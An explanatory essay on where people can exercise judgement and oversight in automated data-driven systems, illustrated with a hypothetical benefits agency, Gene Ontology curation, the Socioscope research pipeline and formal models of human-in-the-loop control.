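# Human judgement and oversight in automated data-driven systems: where people can be placed and what they can do there

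## Data-driven systems and the places where people enter them

A data-driven system produces outputs that depend on patterns or records in large, usually linked, datasets. Credit scoring, bank fraud detection and the ranking of social network posts all work this way, and often no person decides the individual case. People still collect the data, label examples, choose cut-offs, monitor the system as it runs and answer complaints. Human oversight usually means monitoring a system, evaluating its outputs and being able to intervene. How much a person can achieve through oversight depends on where in the system that person is placed and what they can change from there.

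### What makes data big

The simplest definition of big data is digital datasets so large, and growing so fast, that only computers can analyse them. The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli objects in *Scientific Research and Big Data* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) that this definition relies on volume and velocity, two measures that age quickly. If big data are whatever will not fit in a spreadsheet, the meaning of the term changes whenever the software improves.

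Leonelli gives more weight to what people can do with the data. danah boyd and Kate Crawford, whom she cites, identified big data with "the capacity to search, aggregate and cross-reference large datasets". One of Leonelli's examples is population nutrition, which researchers can study by combining sales data from supermarkets and restaurants with blood tests and hospital admissions for malnutrition. Combining these sources is useful even if none of them is enormous.

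People have never agreed much on what "big data" means. In *Big data, bigger dilemmas*, Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues (2015) mention an international meeting of officials in 2013 at which all 150 delegates had heard of big data but only about a tenth were prepared to define it. They sort existing definitions by whether they emphasise the product (the data's size, speed and structure), the process (the computing needed for storage, search and analysis) or cognition (the limits of what a human mind can take in). They quote a comparison that puts all the words a person hears in a lifetime at less than a terabyte of text, while Facebook, by their figures, was collecting more than 500 terabytes a day in 2012.

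Size and linkage raise separate difficulties for human judgement. In a large dataset, people can look at only some of the cases. To link records, somebody must decide, or write a rule for deciding, whether "J. Novak" in a tax register and "Jana Novak" in a rent register are the same woman, and whether both registers use the same definition of "income". Mistakes are not obvious afterwards, because an incorrectly merged record looks as tidy as a correct one.

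### Socio-technical systems and ecologies

The word "socio-technical" comes from coal mining. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace it to the Tavistock Institute, which British social scientists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. One of its first clients, the owner of a large mine, had bought machinery that could shave whole faces of coal. Output per worker should have risen considerably, but discontent and slowdowns among the miners cancelled out the gain. Eric Trist later wrote the history of the socio-technical idea.

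Trist and his colleagues watched the miners at work and interviewed them. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel, and the owner paid them by weight, so a team could see at once what it had produced and compete with its neighbours. The new machines needed many men at once. The teams broke up, men lost their skilled roles, and management now measured output in aggregate. The researchers concluded that neither the machinery nor the workforce alone explained the shortfall, and that repairing it required treating the two as one unit.

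Such a unit is called a socio-technical system, and it consists of a technology together with the people, rules and organisation through which it has its effects. Chen and Metcalf distinguish this idea from the truism that technology affects society, which still treats the two as separate things that sometimes interact. In an automated benefits office, the caseworkers' targets and the wording of the appeal form belong to the system as much as the statistical model does.

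Systems also connect with other systems, organisations and people to form a socio-technical ecology, in which the output of one is the input of others. For example, an employer's payroll software supplies the tax register, the tax register supplies the benefits office, and the benefits office's debt notices reach a credit bureau. Outputs can also return to the system that produced them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a loop in which data feed a model, the model feeds an agent (software that takes steps towards a goal), and the agent's actions create new data. A family that wrongly loses a benefit may fall into rent arrears, and the arrears may then enter the data for next year's model.

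### Insertion points

An insertion point is a step at which a person's judgement can change what the system does next or how it is built. This is a working term, as the literature has no settled definition. The technology analyst Benedict Evans describes a similar idea in *Humans in the loop*, where he writes that much of the design of services such as Google and Facebook lies in finding "the right points of leverage to apply people". Most of his examples are of people who do not know they are being used this way. Google, for instance, began with links that the makers of web pages had already placed for their own reasons. Each link carried a judgement and moved the ranking slightly, so it falls within the definition, but only just, because the person who made it was judging a web page and had no view of the ranking.

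Suppose that a regional agency pays a monthly supplement to low-income households and receives 40,000 applications a year. Its software links each application to tax, payroll and rent records. A model trained on past files then scores the application from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely the household is to qualify. The software starts the payment if the score is 80 or above, sends a refusal if it is below 20, and passes the remaining files to a caseworker. Anyone who receives a refusal can appeal.

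People can serve four functions in a data-driven system. They can create the data, the model and its rules, or operate the system by handling live cases. They can also do quality control, which means routinely finding and correcting faulty records, labels and decisions. The fourth function is assessment, in which people judge whether the system as a whole does what it should, before launch and at intervals afterwards.

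| Function | Step | Possible insertion point |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Linking records | A data officer decides which near-matches count as the same person |
| Creation | Labelling past files | A caseworker marks an old refusal as mistaken, so that the model does not learn from it as if it were correct |
| Creation | Setting cut-offs | Managers choose 20 and 80 |
| Operation | Middle band of scores | A caseworker decides the file |
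| Operation | Appeal | An appeals officer replaces a refusal with a payment |
| Quality control | Monthly sample | A reviewer decides 200 closed files afresh and returns faulty records for correction |
| Assessment | Trial before launch | A panel compares the model's results with last year's decisions and can block the launch |
| Assessment | Yearly review | The agency compares error rates between groups of claimants and can rebuild or withdraw the model |

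These points differ widely in how many people they affect. A caseworker's decision changes one file. If 3 per cent of applications score between 20 and 25, managers who raise the lower cut-off from 20 to 25 send 1,200 households a year straight to refusal, and they can do it in one meeting. An appeal can affect one case or many. Granting it helps one claimant, but if the officer also reports that a payroll record belonged to somebody else, and a data officer corrects the matching rule, the appeal also serves as quality control and helps people who never complained.

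A step is an insertion point if the person there could change what happens next by thinking differently about the case. A person can be necessary to a step without meeting this test. If the agency's payment software cannot read the model's scores, for example, a clerk might have to copy each one from one screen to another. The system would stop without her, but she adds no judgement. She would add it if she had the authority to reject a score that the file contradicts, even if her job title stayed the same. That authority may still have no effect if she has only forty seconds for each file.

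EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, reports a proposal that sorts human operators similarly. An operator may be a "technical bandaid" who makes up for what the machine cannot yet do, a "social knower" who interprets what only a person can, a "machine trainer" who produces data, or a "legal actor" who carries the responsibility. The copying clerk is a bandaid, and the caseworker with the middle band is at best a social knower. The legal actor is the awkward role, because an agency can make someone answerable for a refusal without giving that person any means of preventing it.

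### In, on and over the loop

Another set of terms describes how closely a person follows individual decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when there are exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results.

If the benefits agency wanted caseworkers in the loop for everything, one of them would have to approve every payment and refusal before it took effect. With 250 working days a year, that makes 160 files a day. Four caseworkers would each have 40, or about eleven minutes per file in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. With a supervisor on the loop, the software would issue payments and refusals without waiting for approval. The supervisor would watch the daily figures and could halt letters if, for example, refusals in one town tripled the week after a large employer changed its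 payroll software. The agency's directors are over the loop. They might decide that no more than one refusal in 200 may be wrong and look at the results each quarter, without ever opening a file.

One agency can use all these arrangements at once. The system as first described puts a caseworker in the loop only for scores between 20 and 80. A supervisor could be on the loop for the other scores, and directors could oversee the whole system.

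What the person approves also matters. Darapaneni and colleagues insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the benefits case, a score of 14 is a prediction, "refuse" is a recommendation, entering the refusal in the register is the decision, and withholding the payment is the execution. A caseworker in the loop stands between recommendation and decision. A supervisor on the loop usually comes in later, and if the software executes its decisions immediately, the household has already lost the money by then. A five-day delay before execution would give the supervisor time to stop the refusal from taking effect.

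The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" best describe people's roles in operating a system, and are poorly suited to roles in creating one. The caseworkers who label old files are in none of these positions, although every later score depends on their work. The copying clerk handles every case but does not approve any of them.

### Two opposed expectations

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, published an essay called "The End of Theory". Kevin Kelly reproduced its central passage on his blog, The Technium. Anderson argued that with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) researchers could stop building models of why things happen, and instead run statistical algorithms over all the data and accept the correlations they found: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." He was ready to give up linguistics, sociology and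 psychology, among other fields. If he were right, nobody at the benefits agency would need a view of why households fall into poverty, or of which facts in a file matter.

*The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply published three days later by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay a new low for the magazine. Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo raised a more substantial objection, which Leonelli summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They showed that very large databases must contain correlations that arise from size alone, and concluded that the analysis of big data cannot tell these from meaningful ones.

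Suppose a data set records 1,000 attributes of each household, none of them really connected with any other. An analyst checks every pair with a test that wrongly finds a connection in one unconnected pair in a thousand. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so about 500 will appear to be connected. With 2,000 attributes, about 2,000 pairs will.

This does not quite establish Calude and Longo's conclusion. The analyst can repeat the test on fresh, independent data, and probably at most one of the 500 accidental pairs will pass again. But fresh data from the same source cannot remove a distortion that both samples share. If caseworkers used to refuse applicants without a fixed address, whatever the rules said, the correlation between having no fixed address and not qualifying will pass the test every time, and only someone who knows the rules or the history of the office can recognise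 it as a mistake.

Leonelli also discusses a more careful version of Anderson's position. Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa defend what they call agnostic science, which is forecasting that succeeds without understanding the phenomenon or claiming to. This is hard to fault when the problem is well specified, but the difficulty then lies in specifying it. Old case files, for example, are much better evidence of which applicants caseworkers would have accepted than of which applicants qualify under the law. Leonelli herself holds that the fit between a method and the data depends on matters such as the goals of the inquiry, which no statistical procedure can settle. In her view, using these tools responsibly therefore requires more human intelligence at chosen points, and the tools must be open to scrutiny and modification.

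The opposite expectation is that people will remain part of automated systems. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), Ekbia and Nardi argued that automation had been designed to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, and that newer technologies draw them back in by pushing critical tasks onto end users. They named this heteromation. In a 2017 post for CASTAC's anthropology blog, they described it as labour that combines human and machine capacities, for little or no pay, to the benefit of the machines' owners. Their examples include shoppers who scan their own groceries, citizen science volunteers, writers of online reviews and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small paid tasks.

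Others have found the same pattern behind machines with a reputation for autonomy. Ekbia, Nardi and Sabanovic (2015) found that social robots needed human labour for any meaningful operation, which media and academic accounts left out. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, extend the analysis to current AI and the people who annotate its data, moderate content and check facts, often in precarious conditions. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024) makes the strongest claim. It compares self-service checkouts with content moderation and treats the human fix as a permanent and constitutive feature of automated systems. Two case studies can show that people do this work now and that companies understate it, but not that it is permanent, since engineers are trying to close some of the gaps that people fill today.

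The two expectations can both be right about the same system, because Anderson's claim concerns whether anyone must understand a subject in order to predict it, while Ekbia and Nardi write about labour and who gets paid for it. A model could embody nobody's theory of poverty and still be built on the work of thousands of badly paid annotators. So the plentiful evidence of heteromation does not by itself show that human judgement matters. Someone who labels ten thousand old benefit files at a few cents each is indispensable to the model, but the agency decides, when it makes the data, whether that person may mark a file as undecidable or object that the categories are wrong.

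## Human judgement in making data and models

Before the benefits agency's model scores its first application, people choose the past files it will learn from, put them into one format, label them, link them to other records and pick a method for building the model from the resulting data. A mistake at any of these steps can affect every score.

### Data journeys

Leonelli follows data from the people who produce them to the people who later use them, and calls this route a data journey. *Does big data require a methodological change in medical research?* lists de-contextualisation and re-contextualisation among the stages she distinguishes. In de-contextualisation, people remove a record's local circumstances so that they can put it alongside records from elsewhere. In re-contextualisation, later users recover enough of those circumstances to judge what they can learn from the record, which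 they must do before they can sensibly reuse it.

Suppose the agency has 120,000 closed files from the past three years. The rules on savings changed halfway through, so the project team must choose between using all the files, half of which were decided under a repealed rule, and using only the 60,000 recent ones. The team must also decide whether to include paper applications. Leaving them out saves work, but if older people prefer paper, the model will be trained on few of their cases. Ulrich Krohs coined the term "convenience experimentation" for a similar habit in laboratories, where researchers adopt a design because the tools are available, even if it suits the question badly. Leonelli describes this habit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

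Formatting data also involves choices. Some employers report weekly pay and others monthly. A programmer who converts a weekly wage of €300 to monthly pay by multiplying it by four records €1,200, while one who multiplies it by 52 and divides by twelve records €1,300. If the income limit is €1,250, the household qualifies only under the first formula.

Each file then needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The obvious label is the caseworker's decision, or the appeals officer's if the applicant appealed. Most refused applicants never appeal, though, so somebody has to decide whether to trust those refusals or pay a caseworker to reopen some of them.

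To link the files with payroll records, a data officer decides how closely names, birth dates and addresses must match. A loose rule assigns some applicants a stranger's income, which may lose them the supplement, while a strict rule leaves others with no payroll record and makes them look poorer than they are. Linkage can also spread errors from one unreliable source to the databases connected to it.

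Finally, an analyst compares two models on 10,000 files. One makes 300 mistakes, 200 of them wrong refusals. The other makes 400, 50 of them wrong refusals. Which model is better depends on how much worse it is to refuse a family in need than to pay one that isn't in need, and the analyst can't determine that from the files.

The finished dataset shows none of these choices unless somebody has written them down. The record of where data came from and what people did to them is called their provenance. Leonelli, in *The challenges of big data biology* (2019), connects provenance with trust because researchers hesitate to rely on data whose history nobody has documented.

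### What data are evidence for

How much these choices matter depends partly on what data are. Leonelli distinguishes two views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the representational view, data are traces of the world with a fixed content, so collecting more data means collecting more facts. For example, a teacher counts the pupils in her class and writes the number in the register. Analysts can later combine it with numbers from other schools and interpret it well or badly, but its content stays the same.

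Leonelli defends the relational view, on which an object counts as data only when somebody treats it as possible evidence for a claim, in a way that others can in principle examine. A tourist's photograph of a plant becomes data when a botanist studying the region's plants needs it, and can stop being data when the botanist loses interest. Leonelli argues that one can therefore assess the quality of data only for a particular investigation, because one group may use as data what another treats as noise.

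A payroll record that shows €2,100 when the employer paid €1,200 is wrong whatever it is used for, but a correct record can still be poor evidence for some questions. If an agency's rent register contains the rents written into leases, it is good evidence of what landlords charge and much weaker evidence of what tenants pay, since some tenants share and others are in arrears. A housing researcher and a benefits officer could reasonably disagree about the register's quality even if both accept that every entry is correct.

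### How curators build the Gene Ontology

Curation means selecting, labelling, correcting and documenting data so that others can use them. Biology has full-time curators. *Openness and trust in data-intensive science* uses Leonelli's description of the life sciences as "data-centric", meaning that biologists value gathering and integrating data as a contribution to discovery, not merely as a by-product of testing theories.

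The Gene Ontology, which dates from 1999, is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. It had 39,906 terms in July 2025 (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). Curators define the terms and the relations between them, for example that one process is a type of another. Annotators then attach genes to the terms, often on the evidence of a published experiment. A biologist who looks up a term can retrieve the genes attached to it and to every narrower term beneath it, so where curators place a term determines what other people find.

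*How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) describes how curators corrected the classification of serotonin secretion. Nerve cells use serotonin to send signals, but mast cells also release it during inflammation. Curators had originally placed "serotonin secretion" under "neurotransmitter secretion" and "hormone secretion", because those were the only roles they had considered. Later a curator added "serotonin secretion during acute inflammatory response" as a narrower term. This implied that the inflammatory process was a kind of neurotransmitter secretion, so a search for genes involved in neurotransmitter secretion could also have returned genes for inflammation. The curators moved the general term and created a separate one for nerve signalling.

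Other revisions were needed because research communities used the same word with different meanings. The ontology followed animal biologists in using "gametogenesis" for the formation of gametes, but plant biologists used it for the generation of a gametophyte, a phase in a plant's life cycle. Curators tightened the definition and added a separate term for the plant process. New discoveries also led to changes. The definition of "cytoskeleton", a cell's internal framework, applied only to eukaryotic cells (those with a nucleus) until evidence accumulated that bacteria have such structures too. Deleting the word "eukaryotic" let annotators record bacterial genes under the term.

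Even the basic relation "part of" led to an error in the ontology. Most eukaryotes have a major and a minor spliceosome, complexes that edit genetic messages, and both contain a component called U5 snRNP. Curators had therefore recorded U5 snRNP as part of both. Baker's yeast has U5 snRNP but no minor spliceosome, so the ontology wrongly implied that some yeast genes were at work in one. The curators introduced a relation in the other direction, "has part", which let them record that the minor spliceosome contains U5 snRNP without implying anything about organisms that lack a minor spliceosome.

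Connecting the Gene Ontology to other vocabularies can import their conventions. *The Gene Ontology resource* gives the example of ChEBI, a vocabulary of chemicals that records roles a substance may have, such as "drug", whereas relations in the Gene Ontology must always hold. Automatic inference across the two made "ATP binding" a type of "drug binding", although ATP is the ordinary energy carrier of every cell. Curators stopped using ChEBI's roles for these inferences.

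This work continues even when the vocabulary is nearly complete. Aleksander and colleagues report that curators added 768 terms and removed 4,173 in the three years to July 2025. To retire one group of terms, for proteins that bind to modified histones, they had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. The cuts were partly a response to users, who had often complained that their analyses returned long lists of nearly identical terms. But the same experiment can give different results with a different release, so researchers now have to cite the release they used. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* warns that curators can remove a gene's link to a term even when the link was not a mistake.

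Leonelli and colleagues conclude that such changes need curators who understand both the biology and the computing, although they expected standard solutions to automate some of the work. Several of them had worked on the ontology themselves, but their examples do support the need for biological knowledge. The serotonin terms were logically consistent before the correction, so a program checking only for contradictions would have missed the error.

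### Correlations, methods and the question of fit

Leonelli and others generalise from this kind of work. They argue that somebody must judge whether the data, the method and the question fit one another, because data are evidence only in relation to a question, large datasets contain meaningless correlations, and no method suits all data. One objection is that software can now make these judgements, but this is a stronger objection to some parts of the argument than to others.

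Software can select data for a question. For example, an analyst could instruct a language model to extract everything in a benefit file that bears on the household's rent, and the model might do this more thoroughly than a clerk. But the analyst still has to specify whether money from a relative counts as help with the rent, which a clerk would otherwise have decided file by file.

The part about correlations rests on Calude and Longo's point that the size of a dataset alone produces them. The same kind of mathematics shows that in any group of six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers to one another. This pattern comes from the number of people, so we can't learn anything about them from it.

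The related problem of multiple comparisons concerns how many accidental findings to expect. The common 5 per cent test wrongly passes about one unconnected pair in twenty, so about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs in the earlier example would pass by chance.

Software can correct for this without help, so accidental correlations are not by themselves a reason to employ a person. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, so that a pair passes only if chance would produce so strong a result no more than about once in ten million times. The risk of any false finding among all 499,500 pairs is then at most 5 per cent.

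However, the correction can reject real but weak correlations. A real correlation of 0.05, measured on 5,000 households, would usually pass the ordinary test but almost never pass the strict one. If the agency only wants ideas for further research, it can tolerate some false leads, but it should be much stricter before it refuses anybody money. The correction also requires an accurate count of the comparisons. An analyst who tried twenty definitions of income and kept the most promising has made up to twenty times as many comparisons as the final program records.

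"No free lunch" usually refers to the claim that no method suits all data, but strictly it is a theorem about averages. Suppose a model is trained on the correct answers for three files and must predict the fourth. If every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, half the patterns that match the first three files have "qualifies" in fourth place and half have "does not qualify", so no rule for guessing can do better on average than any other. The same holds for larger datasets.

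In real benefit files, households with similar incomes tend to get similar decisions. An automatic procedure can exploit this by fitting fifty methods to one part of the data, testing them on another part and keeping the best. This often works well, which weakens any claim that an expert must choose the method by hand. But the procedure needs a definition of "best", and it is reliable only if future applicants resemble past ones. Someone who knows that a large factory is about to close may have good reason to doubt that they will, before any change appears in the data.

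John Symons and Jack Horner argue, as Leonelli reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can know the margin of error in complex software without testing every path through the code. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^60 paths, about 1.15 quintillion. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take over 36,000 years. Engineers can still estimate how often the program fails on realistic cases by running it on a sample of them, but the sample gives little assurance about rare cases.

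The replies leave people a smaller role than the original argument did. Software can search, correct for chance and compare methods, but people supply the question and decide which mistakes are worse.

### Language models as annotators and curators

Language models have changed how much labelling people need to do. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons between these models and human coders. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text, and Törnberg (2025) reported that language models outperformed expert coders on political messages from social media. These results are good evidence that a model can apply categories somebody has already defined, but weaker evidence that it can decide what the categories should be.

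The Gene Ontology took part in a test closer to that second task, in which language models drafted new terms and several curators evaluated the results. Aleksander and colleagues write that some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only the more expert curators noticed. They give no error rate, but the finding suggests that junior staff checking a model's work could approve the mistakes they were meant to catch. The consortium has since deployed an agent that researches and drafts terms, with separate software to validate the changes, and is still evaluating the agent.

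The consortium has been stricter about predictions of what genes do. Many entrants in the latest CAFA competition, which compares methods for making these predictions, used deep learning. The consortium judged the predictions too imprecise and keeps them out of the knowledgebase.

People have examined only about one in six of the roughly 108,000 annotations to non-coding RNA genes. Curators made about 13,000 by hand from direct experiments and reviewed another 5,000 that rest on other evidence. Software inferred the remaining 90,000.

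A single human judgement can also determine many annotations. In the PAN-GO project, experts study the family tree of related genes and mark the branches where a function appeared or disappeared. Software then passes the function on to the descendants. Direct experiments cover 68 per cent of human protein-coding genes, while the first version of these reviewed annotations covered 82 per cent and the second covers 84 per cent. However, an error on an early branch could pass to many genes in many species.

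A program that learns to match records from people's decisions can repeat their mistakes. Suppose clerks have decided whether each of 10,000 pairs of records belongs to one person, and have wrongly rejected all 300 pairs in which a woman changed her surname on marriage. A program that copies the clerks perfectly will score 100 per cent against their decisions but be wrong about 3 per cent of the pairs. Testing against the same decisions cannot expose these errors, because the test assumes the clerks were right. Checking the pairs against the marriage register would expose them.

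A language model that has never seen the clerks' decisions might do better on surnames. But it also learned from text that people wrote, and its mistakes may be harder to predict than the clerks'. Either way, the agency needs some pairs for which it knows the correct answer from another source.

### The Socioscope pipeline

The most detailed recent account of how people and software divide this work comes from the Socioscope, a study of organisations trying to make the food system more sustainable. Between 2023 and 2026, its staff and interviewers documented 686 cases in 31 countries, producing about 1,430 hours of recordings and 12.6 million words of transcript. Lahlou and colleagues break the work into 59 events, from finding a farm or restaurant to releasing its data for analysis. For each event, they compare a human version with an automated one and explain which they prefer. Software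 called the Gate stores the data and performs most of the automated steps.

| Event | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a short description of a candidate | Software | The risk is low, and mistakes are easy to spot later |
| Accept or reject the candidate | Research team | The decision shapes the sample |
| Make first contact | Staff | First impressions matter, and automation offers no workable substitute |
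| Conduct the long interview | Interviewer | The quality of the data depends on the relationship |
| Transcribe the recording | Software | It costs 96 per cent less, with no detected loss of quality |
| Translate the transcript | Software | It is faster and cheaper, and people review the names separately |
| Check the material against the protocol | Software | The checklist is fixed, and doubtful cases go to a person |
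| Revise the promotional film | Video editor | AI-assisted edits make the story worse |
| Choose cases to follow over time | Research team | This is a research judgement |

Going by the stated reasons, software handles 25 events, people handle 32, and the other two belong to the participant, who signs the consent forms, and the interviewer, who sends an invoice. Only some of the 32 human steps are insertion points, and the clearest is deciding which organisations enter the sample. By contrast, shipping the cameras takes physical work more than judgement. Staff also arrange the interviewers' dates themselves, though Lahlou and colleagues consider this a reasonable candidate for automation.

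Lahlou and colleagues recommend that a person give the final approval of quality before an interviewer is paid, and they describe the lead researchers or a delegate doing so. This important human step is missing from the list of 59 events. Instead, a language model checks the material and the Gate authorises the payment, on the grounds that the quality decision came earlier. The list also assigns a language model to question interviewers about gaps in their material, but staff in Paris did this in the first phase, and the team has not yet tested the automated version.

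By the authors' own figures for 100 to 500 cases, the mixed arrangement costs about a third less than doing everything by hand. Nearly all the savings come from administrative and mechanical work. The authors kept staff on first contact, which takes €28 of staff time, because a misunderstanding at that stage would cost far more later. These figures are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more case once the staff and software are in place. Fieldwork took about 3,100 person-days, just over half of the 5,800 to 6,000 for all data collection, a total that excludes the technical team and the lead researchers.

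The claim about quality is harder to assess. Lahlou and colleagues cannot yet publish how many errors each stage produced and caught, or how often the transcription software got a word wrong, so "no detected loss" depends on checks whose reliability is unknown. In 2024 the team piloted a comparison of people and language models using 116 questions about eight cases, but the students running it never finished. Nobody has systematically compared the 12.1 million words of machine-translated English with human translations.

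Staff worked through about fifty control points for each of the first 300 cases, and the team later moved more of this checking to language models. In a separate review, a human quality controller scored cases for completeness on 39 points. The 197 cases with reported results covered 60 per cent of the points on average, and the controller flagged 13 for new data collection. But the team rarely sent interviewers back, because the central office was already overloaded.

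The project's best safeguard may be that it never overwrites an original. Analysts can go from any line of a transcript to the recording, and have caught passages this way where the software had attributed an interviewer's words to the interviewee. Keeping the recordings lets people correct a machine's work years later, if they have a reason to check it.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

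Socioscope interviewers have plenty of freedom within a conversation because the questions are open, but they have much less control over the form of the data. A 55-page protocol and four training videos set out the procedure, and interviewers are paid after a satisfactory quality report. In an early trial, Lahlou and colleagues found only five or six of 30 interviewers reliable enough to keep. Some had read the topic guide aloud like a questionnaire, while others had steered interviews towards their own research interests.

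The protocol is strict so that cases can be compared. Interviewers had to list everyone their organisation dealt with and what each side gave and received. Some asked participants to rank these partners instead, which left the grid of exchanges unevenly filled and the cases harder to compare. But a uniform protocol also repeats its designers' oversights. Lahlou and colleagues acknowledge that if the grid has no place for a certain kind of relationship, the same omission occurs 686 times.

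Annotators at the Gene Ontology have more influence over the categories. When no existing term fits an experiment, they can request a new one, so a problem with annotating a single paper can change the terms available to everyone. For many years the ontology grew mainly through such requests. Aleksander and colleagues say that these are becoming less frequent as the vocabulary becomes more complete, and that over the past five years more effort has gone into reviewing it from the top down.

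Most people who label data for AI systems are probably closer to the interviewers, and many have less security. Suppose the benefits agency pays contractors by the file to mark old applications "qualifies" or "does not qualify". One contractor finds a household that separated halfway through the year, so neither answer is right. She loses money if she stops to query the rule, and if she guesses, her guess will look the same as a well-founded label. If 2 per cent of the 120,000 files are like this, the model will learn from 2,400 guesses. An official can prevent all of them by adding one line to the instructions that allows the answer "cannot decide".

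Disagreement between labellers is useful for the same reason. When contractors give different answers, the agency can take the majority answer and treat the rest as errors, or it can ask whether the rule is unclear. In a study of how consistently people code the Socioscope cases, Lahlou and colleagues keep the minority ratings alongside the consensus, which makes it possible to look for unclear rules.

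Replacing the contractors with a language model would make the labels cheaper and perhaps more consistent. It would also give more power to the official who writes the instructions, since the contractors who might have complained about a bad category would be gone. The agency could instruct the model to flag files that fit neither answer, but somebody with the authority to change the rule would still have to review the flagged files.

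## Human judgement while a system runs

Once the software goes live, the benefits agency's managers have to decide at which step people will act and which applications they will see. These are separate choices. For example, caseworkers could decide a tenth of the applications from start to finish, or check one income figure in every application, and both might take the same number of hours.

### Four functions to automate

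In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens considered which steps of a task to automate, using air traffic control as an example. They divided the work into four steps: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action. Designers can automate each step to a different degree, so a system has no single level of automation.

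At the benefits agency, acquisition means fetching the tax, payroll and rent records, and analysis means turning them into a score. Decision selection covers what Darapaneni and colleagues call recommendation and decision, and action is what they call execution. For files in the middle band, a caseworker makes the decision and the software does the rest.

Parasuraman and colleagues described decision selection on a ten-level scale. At level one the computer offers no help. At levels two to four it lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person objects within a time limit. From level seven up it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in whether it tells anyone afterwards. If a caseworker falls ill, a refusal at level five waits until she returns, while a refusal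 at level six goes out when the time limit expires. The five-day delay considered earlier would put the agency's refusals at level six.

They wanted designers to choose these levels mainly by their effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and secondarily by how reliable the automation was and how serious a mistake would be. They accepted a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information if the software was reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions with serious consequences.

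This advice is easy to misapply, because each function depends on the ones before it. A caseworker who decides every file herself still relies on the records the software fetched. If the software has attached a stranger's payroll record and her screen shows only "income €2,100", her authority over the decision is of little use. She would also need to see the name and address on the payroll record.

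### What a person's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how much a person's answers can affect the result. It borrows the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may be wrong, tired or inconsistent from one day to the next.

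A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. A question about whether a household rents or owns its home is not a real query if the agency's software uses the same formula either way. The option of stopping the program does not count either. Chiodo and colleagues use this definition to distinguish three set-ups.

In trivial monitoring, the software makes no real queries, so the person can only let it continue or stop it. A route planner of this kind offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the software makes one real query at the end, and the answer is the result. Here the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the software makes several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and computes something between them. The driver says she wants to visit her sister,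 and the planner asks when, with whom and with how much luggage, then may suggest a train instead of a drive.

The benefits agency could use all of these. A supervisor who can halt letters but not rewrite them does trivial monitoring, and a caseworker who decides a file in the middle band performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might ask the caseworker which of two addresses is current, search the rent register again, and then ask whether a payment from an uncle was a gift or a loan.

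Designs that are mathematically similar can differ in whether people can manage them. If a driver always answers the same 20 yes-or-no questions from a planner, the planner could in principle list every combination of answers at the end and let the driver choose one, which would be almost the same as an endpoint action. But the list would have 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, and as Chiodo and colleagues point out, a person can answer 20 questions but cannot choose sensibly from a million options.

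Each set-up can fail in its own way. Someone who only monitors may lose concentration, or may notice a problem but lack the courage to stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which the operator had nothing to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying them, including as another vehicle and as a bicycle. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the operator 0.2 seconds before. The operator, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

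An attentive operator might have braked long before the warning, but nobody could have relied on the warning. Chiodo and colleagues classify this arrangement as trivial monitoring because the operator could not change how the software made decisions. The label is not a perfect fit, since the operator could steer as well as brake, and so could choose a different course for the car.

Stopping is also less neutral than it appears in the formal model. In the model, a stopped program has no output, but when someone stops a payment at the benefits agency, the household receives no money, just as if the agency had refused it.

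An endpoint action relies entirely on a single judgement, often with no later check. It fails if the person gets an incomplete or confusing summary, or too little time. An involved interaction gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but they can tire, and small biases can accumulate over many answers. The number of questions can also give a false impression of control, since a caseworker might answer a dozen without changing the outcome of any case.

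Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless think that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, mainly because each question reveals something about what the software is doing when it asks. They concede that it makes blame harder to assign. Their reasoning is plausible, but a question shows only what information the software requested, and they acknowledge that a badly designed system could ignore the answer or even act against it. The agency could check whether an answer has any effect by rerunning old files with only that answer changed. If the results never differ, the software may be ignoring the answer, though a limited number of files cannot prove it.

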